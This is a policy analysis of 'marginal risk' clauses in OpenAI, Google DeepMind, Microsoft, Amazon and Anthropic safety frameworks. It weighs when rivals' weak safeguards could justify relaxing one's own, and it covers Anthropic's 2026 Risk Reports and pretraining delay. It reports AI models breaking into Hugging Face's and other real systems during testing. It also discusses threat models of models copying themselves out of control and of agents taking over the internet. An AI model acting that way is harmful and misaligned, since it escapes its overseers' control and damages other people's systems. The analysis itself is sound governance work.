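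The newer open models may have mattered less than OpenAI's conclusion implies. In PaperNotes' figures, Kimi K2 raised the best open score on tacit knowledge from 68.7% to 74.6%, and Qwen3 raised the best score on the long-form questions from 74.4% to 76.8%. But neither beat DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench, the two tests on which the modified gpt-oss was ahead. SecureBio's four tests did not cover the newer models because it finished its analysis before they came out. The claim that gpt-oss added little in biology is therefore well supported for written knowledge but less so for correcting laboratory procedures, where models still fell furthest short of experts.

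The baseline has since moved well past gpt-oss. In an April 2026 ranking by Vals AI, which tests models on work such as law, finance and coding, gpt-oss-120b was 30th out of 32, though the ranking includes closed models. By October 2026, Lambert judged Meta's Muse Spark Open and several Chinese open models to be well ahead of it. Both assessments concern general ability rather than performance on OpenAI's biology tests, but they make it unlikely that gpt-oss adds much today for an attacker who can run a larger model.

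Few developers have followed OpenAI's example in full. Meta's tests of Muse Spark came closest, but that model was closed, and Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open while its full evaluation was still to come. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, who recommend testing modified versions as OpenAI did, still found systematic comparisons uncommon.

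## Clauses that let a developer relax safeguards when a rival has none

For gpt-oss, the comparison with other open models was an extra test. Another part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets a comparison loosen the rules instead. OpenAI added this part, headed "Marginal risk", in the version of 15 April 2025. It applies when another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for the same kind of danger, on four conditions:

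- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI defines severe harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The clause covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only if the rival's system has reached High capability, which significantly increases an existing danger, or Critical capability, which creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI's rules normally require it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards, so the clause could affect development as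 well as release. Fortune (2025) interpreted the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Such a release could happen, but only with safeguards that met all four conditions.

The clause applies even when a rival has only developed a system, which is broader than the reasoning behind it supports. An unreleased model gives outsiders nothing unless somebody steals it. The second condition should stop OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards in such a case, because attackers would have no other model to use.

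A rival's model does not affect whether an OpenAI model counts as High in biology, because the baseline for that rating is the tools available in 2021. OpenAI considers rivals only when it decides what to do about the danger.

Rival models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies protect models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not explain how this should affect the judgment, and a dangerous rival model could be a reason for more caution or for less. If the group treated it as a reason for less, OpenAI would not have to announce this or show that its safeguards were still stronger than the rival's, because the clause's four conditions apply only when OpenAI changes the level of safeguards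 it requires.

### The clause in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. It has no clause on rivals' safeguards, but it did not replace the older Preparedness Framework, which has one. OpenAI (2026) called the older policy "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new one, so the clause remained in force.

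That summer OpenAI faced the situation in which a developer might most want such a clause. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a then unreleased model. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, with the largest planned run of that kind still on hold. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported, the company had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

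OpenAI was tightening its safeguards throughout this period, and neither August statement mentions lowering a safeguard because of a rival. Since the clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge such a change publicly, the omission is some evidence that it had not used the clause for Astra by then, but not that it has never used it.

The clause may not last. In August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

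### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention rivals' safeguards. In version 2, from February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 3.0 dropped that sentence in September 2025. It still allowed Google to lower the recommended security for a model, meaning protection of the weights against theft, if publicly available models had similar abilities and weaker security.

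Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps that provision and lets Google consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models when judging whether its own safeguards against misuse are adequate. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Google can also accept its security as adequate if it matches the security of similar models.

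OpenAI's clause is a conditional exception, whereas Google treats a rival's model as one factor in an ordinary assessment, alongside the strength of its own safeguards, the scale of the release and the history of misuse. Google does not promise to announce that a rival's model influenced its decision, or to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. One of its examples involves a rival whose safeguards are less effective than Google's, but the framework does not require this. Google expressly accepts security that is only equal to the rival's.

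Under their 2025 frameworks, Microsoft and Amazon measure what a model adds to the tools already available. They do this when they rate the model's danger, which is earlier in the process than OpenAI and Google make their comparisons. A strong rival model could therefore keep a Microsoft model below the threshold for extra safeguards, and the same could happen at Amazon if its "existing tools" include other models.

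### The case for relaxing

Safeguards can be expensive even when they prevent no harm. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, although the system covers models during research, not customer use. Safeguards on public models can also block harmless requests, such as the cybersecurity questions that Meta's assistant refused. If everyone whom a safeguard stops can do the same damage with a rival's model, the safeguard has these drawbacks and no benefit, and the developer might prevent more harm by spending the money on something else.

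Strict safeguards can backfire if legitimate users tired of refusals move to a less careful developer, giving it more users and revenue. A clause like OpenAI's might also discourage carelessness. Weak safeguards give a developer lower costs and fewer annoyed customers, but it would expect less of an advantage from them if its competitors were likely to relax theirs too.

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI accept that the basic reasoning is intuitive. They suspect that companies also worry about competition, although none of the frameworks gives this as a reason. They point out that high standards can make up for their cost by attracting customers and staff, preparing a company for regulation and protecting its reputation after an accident.

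The argument for relaxing a safeguard is strongest when the safeguard prevents nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard stops 200 would-be attackers a year and that 99% of them would succeed with a rival's model instead. The safeguard still prevents two attacks a year. Preventing two frauds might not justify keeping it, but preventing two attacks that could each kill thousands of people almost certainly would. OpenAI's clause covers only severe harm, so the share of attackers who can switch has to be extremely close to 100% before the safeguard becomes worthless.

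One developer's safeguards still help against anyone who can't or won't use another developer's model, although they would work better if every developer adopted them. Google therefore goes too far when it writes that some safeguards would reduce risk effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

### Judging somebody else's model

Williams and colleagues describe three steps a developer must take to use such a clause responsibly. The first is to determine whether the rival's model has really crossed a capability threshold. This is difficult even for a developer's own models. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still working out whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, the developer may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. Companies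 do sometimes test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but a company under competitive pressure may still interpret the results in its own favor.

When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it took the safe course and treated the model as though it might be. Applying the same standard to a rival's model would be less safe, because OpenAI would be quicker to conclude that the rival's model was dangerous and that it could relax its own safeguards. The safe assumption about a rival's model is therefore that it is less capable than it looks. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation suits this problem well, but Google's framework does not state an equivalent standard of proof.

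The next step is to determine whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and a tester may not discover all of them by prompting the model. For example, a tester might see the model answer a dangerous question without knowing that the company would close the account an hour later. Two companies can also get equally good results by different methods. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge how well their own safeguards work, let alone a competitor's.

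Both steps are much easier when the rival has published its weights. Anyone can then test the model as thoroughly as they like and find out how easily its refusals can be removed. There is no hidden monitoring to overlook, and the rival cannot withdraw the model later. A strong open-weight model is therefore the best justification a developer could have for relaxing its safeguards, and a closed rival is a much weaker one.

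Finally, the developer has to show that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. To do this, it must decide how large an increase is meaningful, then work out which safeguards it could weaken and by how much. OpenAI does not define "meaningfully", and Anthropic's 2025 policy, which had a similar clause, described the increase only as "small". The frameworks also do not explain how a company would carry out any of the three steps.

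Two models that cross the same threshold can also pose different levels of danger. OpenAI's High category covers everything from a model that barely qualifies to one just short of Critical. A rival's model at the bottom of that range could trigger OpenAI's clause for a model near the top, even though an attacker who lost access to OpenAI's model would have only a much worse substitute.

### Would attackers switch?

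Williams and colleagues argue that, even when the two models are equally capable, relaxing safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if three conditions hold. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. These judgments rest mostly on reasoning, because the brief presents no data on how attackers choose models.

Attackers can only use a rival's riskier model if they know about it. Somebody planning an attack may try the best-known chatbot, unaware that a more obscure one would be more helpful. If the developer of the well-known chatbot relaxes its safeguards, that person's chance of success goes up. This worry applies most to people acting alone, because organised criminals can pay somebody else to search for a more helpful model, as WormGPT's customers did.

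If OpenAI announces that it is lowering its safeguards because a particular rival has none, it tells attackers where to find an unprotected model. If it doesn't name the rival, outsiders will find it hard to check whether OpenAI has met its other conditions for lowering them. Naming the rival would also strengthen the case for lowering safeguards, because attackers would be more likely to know about the alternative, but only by making the world more dangerous.

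Switching also has to be easy. Williams and colleagues expect it to be in most cases. But models differ in how much computing power they need and how hard they are to set up, and moving from a closed service to an open model can be especially difficult. BLOOM, for example, needed months of skilled work that GPT-3's paid service did not, and somebody with only a laptop cannot run a model as large as Kimi K2.

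Open-weight rivals are the easiest to assess, but they can be the hardest for an unskilled attacker to use. Attackers can easily switch to a closed rival with weak safeguards, but a competitor will struggle to prove how weak those safeguards are. The strongest case for relaxing safeguards would be a rival open model that other companies also offer as a simple online service without adding safeguards of their own, because it would be easy to examine and use.

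The last condition is that attackers gain nothing from combining the two models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that people can cause harm by combining models that are each safe on their own, which is evidence against this. Different models have different strengths, so a second model with weak safeguards may be useful even to someone who already has the first.

That finding partly supports the other side too. If attackers can already get what they need by using a well-protected model alongside an unprotected one, the protections on the first achieve less than its developer thinks. But they may still slow attackers down or limit how much help the stronger model provides. To claim that removing them would change nothing, a developer would have to test the models together as well as separately, which is much more work than comparing their scores.

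Williams and colleagues do not present their list as complete. For example, two developers' safeguards might fail at different times, so an attacker who can try both models is more likely to find one whose safeguards have failed. Still, the list is a useful minimum for anyone who wants to rely on the argument.

### Accidents and loss of control

The argument that people would switch to a rival's model applies only to those looking for a dangerous one, and victims of accidents are not. If a developer relaxes its safeguards against bad medical advice, for example, its own users become less safe, however careless its rivals are. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

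Most of these accidents fall outside OpenAI's clause, which covers only three kinds of capability and only very large-scale harms. But the clause does cover loss of control, because one of the three capabilities is speeding up AI research, which OpenAI fears could outpace human oversight. It also covers hacking, where OpenAI's safeguards must protect against the model itself as well as malicious users.

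Events in 2026 show why a rival's weak safeguards are a poor reason to relax that second kind of safeguard. An unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems, and according to Axios, Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during testing. Neither company's breaches made the other's less harmful. OpenAI responded by isolating its models more thoroughly and monitoring them more closely. It would have had just as much reason to do this if a competitor had been running similar models with no isolation, and perhaps more, because escaped systems from two companies could interact.

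Google draws part of this distinction. It may consider other companies' public models when assessing misuse, but its list of factors for misalignment and AI research omits them and instead includes how Google's own model tends to behave. This is an improvement on a clause that treats all dangers alike.

It does not extend the distinction to security, though. Google may accept security that merely matches that of similar models, even for models that can accelerate AI research. This makes sense if the only worry is theft, since a thief could steal the other company's model instead. But Google notes that security also protects against a model copying itself out of the company's control, and a competitor's weak security does not make that less likely at Google.

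### The race to the bottom

The most common objection to these clauses is that they let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues describe how one company's decision to abandon a safeguard could lead others to lower theirs in quick succession. (They also worry about small increases in risk that accumulate slowly, which a later section covers.)

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a policy of matching whichever of them has the weaker safeguards. A's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and B's stop 70%, so A relaxes to 70%. Then B rushes out a new model whose safeguards turn out to stop only 50%, and A relaxes to match. B's policy now gives it no reason to fix the mistake, since its safeguards are as good as A's, so both developers stay at 50% indefinitely.

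OpenAI's "more protective" condition prevents this outcome because two companies cannot each be more protective than the other, so they cannot both use the clause against each other at the same time. If both companies had adopted it, A could relax only to slightly above B's 70%, perhaps to 71%. B could not use A as a reason to relax, because its safeguards would already be weaker than A's. If B slipped to 50%, A could go down to 51%, but B would still be below its own required level and would have to repair its safeguards. Once it did, A would have to improve too, since it had promised to *keep* its safeguards above B's.

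The condition works much less well when a third developer, C, has no such policy. If C's safeguards stop only 20% of dangerous requests, A and B could both point to C and relax to 21%. OpenAI's clause requires it to remain more protective than "the other AI developer", which means the one that triggered the clause, not the rest of the industry, and it doesn't specify by how much. In practice safeguards don't reduce to a single percentage, so a company could also claim to be ahead because its monitoring was better, even if its refusals were worse.

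The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise should stop A and B from going all the way down to 21%. Some attackers would not have found C's model or been able to use it, and after the change many of them would succeed with A's or B's. But the decision depends on the same difficult judgments about rivals and attackers, and under OpenAI's framework the company makes them itself. Its Safety Advisory Group advises, its leadership decides and a committee of its board provides oversight. OpenAI promises to share information that outsiders can check, but it does not commit to having anyone else confirm the result before it acts.

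Public acknowledgement may restrain a company more than it appears to. According to Williams and colleagues, a company could be more exposed to lawsuits if it recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and later weakened them because of a competitor, since it could no longer argue that the harm was unforeseeable. An announcement under OpenAI's clause would put those steps on record and could also damage public trust. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to advise against using the clause, but also some reason to prefer the ordinary assessment of safeguards, where the company can take a rival's model into account without announcing it.

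OpenAI could close the largest gap by setting minimum safeguards that it would keep whatever any other developer did. It would sometimes maintain safeguards that prevented very little, but a single reckless company could lead it to relax its safeguards only as far as that minimum.

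## Anthropic's 2026 policy: separating its own risk from the industry's

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risk acceptably low. The new framework lists safeguards that Anthropic expects to maintain whatever other developers do. Anthropic now distinguishes the safety it can provide alone from the safety it thinks the whole industry should provide, and it has a procedure for going ahead when the industry falls short.

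### From an emergency exception to a new default

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It could loosen this commitment in response to a rival's behaviour only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was probably imminent, where AI would help with the defence. The company promised to consult governments first and to make its case publicly as far as possible.

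Version 2.0, in October 2024, had a much broader exception in a footnote, which an ordinary commercial competitor could now trigger. It applied if any leading developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a little risk, so it might lower the safeguards it required of itself. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

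Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the company's main commitment, which was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with two lists, one of Anthropic's own plans and one of recommendations for the industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this structure.

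The two lists can differ widely. One threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. For such models, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on specific threats. It recommends that the industry go further, with safeguards that even well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat and security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND.

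Anthropic's 2026 policy lets it continue unless particular conditions require a delay, whereas it previously had to pause unless a rival's recklessness justified an exception. This change of default matters more than the wording of either exception, because the evidence about rivals is usually unclear and that uncertainty now favours continuing.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic reasons that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If it paused to make its models safer while others released models with weak protections, those developers would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

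This argument combines two claims. The first is that one company's pause would prevent little harm, which is the reasoning behind OpenAI's and Google's clauses on rivals. The second is that the pause would do harm by removing a good influence. The second claim is much stronger because it implies that the marginal risk of Anthropic's continuing is negative.

In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's position with rough numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if your company develops it quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The argument depends on the 20-point gap, though, and a competitor with equal confidence in itself can reverse the figures and reach the same conclusion. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to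 90%, both companies should prefer it, but neither can bring it about by stopping alone.

When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Some companies had also added filters for dangerous biological requests, and California, New York and the EU had begun to require safety frameworks. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that a company does more to raise others' standards when it leads, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence along with its race to better safety, and that even its own safety standards are far too low. If he is right,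 Anthropic may be wrong to want to preserve its influence.

Anthropic also had more practical reasons for the change. It had expected its capability thresholds to produce agreement about when AI had become dangerous, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but those results were ambiguous too, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Government action had been slow. Some of the safeguards the old policy would eventually have required looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND considers the highest of its own security levels "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably take help from the national security community.

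Anthropic could have kept the old promise and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That seems right, since an openly weaker promise is easier to criticise than one that sounds strong but is loosely defined.

### What Anthropic must do to rely on marginal risk

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify them. It has to follow a special procedure if it finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk:

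1. Acknowledge that a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' systems.
2. Compare the abilities and safeguards of its current and future models with those of relevant competitors, and explain how the comparison affected its assessment.
3. Set out the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models available or developing more capable ones.
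4. Report what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.
5. If marginal risk played a "major role" in the decision, obtain explicit approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that it set up to hold it to its public mission.

The first and fourth steps developed from the promises in the 2024 footnote. The approval step is new. For an ordinary Risk Report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Trust. Requiring more approval for the weaker kind of argument is sensible, and OpenAI's clause has no equivalent. But OpenAI has to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it points to, a condition Anthropic's procedure doesn't include.

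The procedure also leaves a gap between Risk Reports, which Anthropic doesn't publish with each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a shorter analysis, which the policy does not require the board or the Trust to approve. Read literally, the policy could therefore allow Anthropic to justify a release between reports by citing a rival's model, and obtain the special approval only afterwards. The policy also doesn't define a "major role" or specify who decides whether marginal risk has played one.

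Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" fits a model that people can already download, but not a competitor's plan to train a new model next year, at least not if governments or companies can agree to prevent it. Treating such plans as fixed would assume that the coordination Anthropic advocates will fail.

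### Thresholds measured against the past

For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. In a footnote, it illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This is a pre-AI baseline, so competitors' models don't make the threshold harder to reach.

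Anthropic can use competitors' current models as the baseline when it decides what to do next. Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic has a model that can replace the specialists, and two rivals already sell models that can too. Anthropic's model crosses the threshold because it is a large step from 2023. But it may add very little to what the rivals already sell, and Anthropic could give this as a reason to release it.

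The two comparisons are compatible because the first shows how dangerous the ability is and the second helps decide how to respond. Using the fixed baseline first is useful because Anthropic has to admit that the model is dangerous before it can argue that releasing it changes little. A company that used only the post-AI baseline could skip that admission. But crossing a threshold no longer settles what Anthropic must do, so the fixed baseline is now better at making Anthropic disclose a danger than at making it act with restraint.

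For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic uses another baseline, the pace of progress before AI contributed much to the work. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition concerns the overall pace. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, but the tools kept it at its old speed, Anthropic would not count that as crossing the threshold, even though the tools doubled the pace relative to a world without them. It reasoned that a steady trend might well continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration.

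### The commitments in Appendix A

The remaining obligations to delay are in an appendix on competitors. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic commits to do | Must it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
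| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge | Yes, until it matches them |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

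In the first scenario, Anthropic can slow down without falling behind its competitors. In the second, it can't use competition as an excuse, because its competitors are being careful too. In the third, good practice spreads without stopping anyone's work.

None of them covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for changing the policy, and it has no specific obligation to delay in such a race. This may also be the usual situation. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lasting lead will be hard to find. The second scenario also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive one could prevent it from applying.

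Anthropic responds that the appendix sets a minimum. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and the policy now adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic can therefore be more cautious than the appendix requires, but outsiders can't hold it to a promise to consider pausing.

### The Risk Reports of 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, assessed four risks in both absolute and marginal terms. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new types of weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

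Anthropic used "absolute" in an unusual sense here, to mean the risk that the industry would pose if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. This differs from the actual aggregate risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that four developers' systems pose independent risks of catastrophe. Anthropic's system has a 1% chance of causing one each year, and each of the others, with weaker safeguards, has a 3% chance. The actual total is 9.6%, of which Anthropic adds about 0.9 percentage points. If all four developers were like Anthropic, the total would be 3.9%. Anthropic's measure is useful because a company can't excuse itself by pointing to worse competitors, but it leaves out the risk that people actually face.

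The February decision did not depend on marginal risk. Anthropic concluded that the risks were low and that the benefits of continuing to develop and deploy AI outweighed them, because doing so kept the company in a position to do good. It counted only benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole, such as making safety practices easier for others to adopt and informing policymakers. This standard is fairly strict, since people could get many of the ordinary benefits of AI from other companies. Anthropic expected the argument from benefits to matter more if the risks rose.

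However, Anthropic's view that it didn't yet need a marginal-risk argument depended on its risk ratings being accurate. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material, and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered the company's activities up to 15 July, including the more capable Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the report for again giving both the absolute and the marginal risk. Anthropic raised one rating above "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company did so because of uncertainty rather than new evidence, and thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Risks of that size are far below the level at which the special procedure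 applies. Marginal risk therefore probably did not carry much weight in any release the August report covers.

So far, the procedure appears to be meant for future use. Its first real test will come when Anthropic has to write that the industry-wide risk is high and that it intends to proceed anyway.

### The dropped pause and the reliance on self-reporting

Critics can fairly say that Anthropic gave up its pause commitment just as it was becoming likely to matter. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew this one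 partly because it expected such a sacrifice.

The defence of the new policy is that the old promise was weaker than it looked. Since October 2024, Anthropic had been able to lower its required safeguards if a rival was reckless enough, and the safeguards for the most dangerous models were largely undefined. The new policy more accurately describes what the company would probably have done in a close race, and it requires more disclosure. Some parts of the old policy had also already achieved their purpose. Anthropic says that having to comply led it to build stronger filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025 and still promises to maintain or improve.

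This is a good defence of changing the policy, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the whole commitment. Anthropic could have kept an obligation to pause above some very high level of absolute risk, whatever its competitors were doing. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the policy contains no test for deciding that.

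The other main weakness is that Anthropic itself assesses its models, its competitors' safeguards and the size of its lead, and it has a commercial interest in the result of each assessment. The policy requires outside review only in two cases, either when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, or when the Trust asks for a review. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report.

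METR reviewed the August section on misaligned models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic also gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for omissions and misrepresentations. That took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web, and the resulting review began by acknowledging a conflict of interest. Such a check may catch mistakes, but it can't be independent, especially when the question is whether Claude itself is trustworthy.

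Some of the internal checks are stronger. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and staff can report violations anonymously. An outside firm reviews Anthropic's compliance with the main procedures about once a year, but does not review the quality of Anthropic's judgments. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and it has since begun working with them. These evaluators could make a future marginal-risk argument much more credible, particularly if they can see what Anthropic knows about its competitors and publish their disagreements.

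### The six-week delay

Anthropic's policy had left it free to slow down, and on 30 November 2026 it did so. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making future models more capable.

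The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect.

The forecasters judged a delay by its marginal effect, comparing a world in which Anthropic delays with one in which it doesn't. Anyone who accepts that a release is harmless because it adds little should also accept that a delay that changes little is nearly useless.

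Competitors overtaking Anthropic is only part of the reason the estimate is small. Anthropic is postponing one training run, but its research continues, so it still makes much of the progress it would have made during those weeks. For the same reason, a six-week delay to every company's pretraining might achieve less than it seems to if their research carried on. The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the forecasters' model because it limits the use of new models in research. If Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is still limited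 because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Others doubted the gesture was worth much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h towards a cliff in thick fog, and thought Anthropic was offering to slow to 85 km/h. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Lifland thought the essay was a step in the right direction, but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US negotiated an international slowdown.

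Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he wanted the benefits of AI and didn't want authoritarian states to build it first. The most direct of his several reasons for a shorter delay was that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The forecast of two to three days concerns when dangerous abilities will arrive, so it doesn't measure the benefit of better security and alignment. A model that arrives three days later but is much harder to steal, or much less likely to act against its operators, could be worth six weeks of delay.

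In September, Amodei (2026) had explained the urgency in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI models that had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock replied that his proposals would provide far less time than that.

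His remaining reason depends on other companies. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that companies were under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that governments should help develop ways to slow down together. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards rules he wants the law to impose on everyone. He also argues that responsible practices spread because employees and customers reward them, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. By his account, six weeks is a very substantial delay when competitors are only a few months apart, so Anthropic gives up a lot to send this signal. If the delay persuades OpenAI or Congress to act, its effects would also include the resulting slowdown, which the estimate of two to three days leaves out.

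## Which comparison the EU code and US state laws allow

Amodei wants the law to bind every developer at once. Existing laws don't, but they affect which comparisons a developer can rely on.

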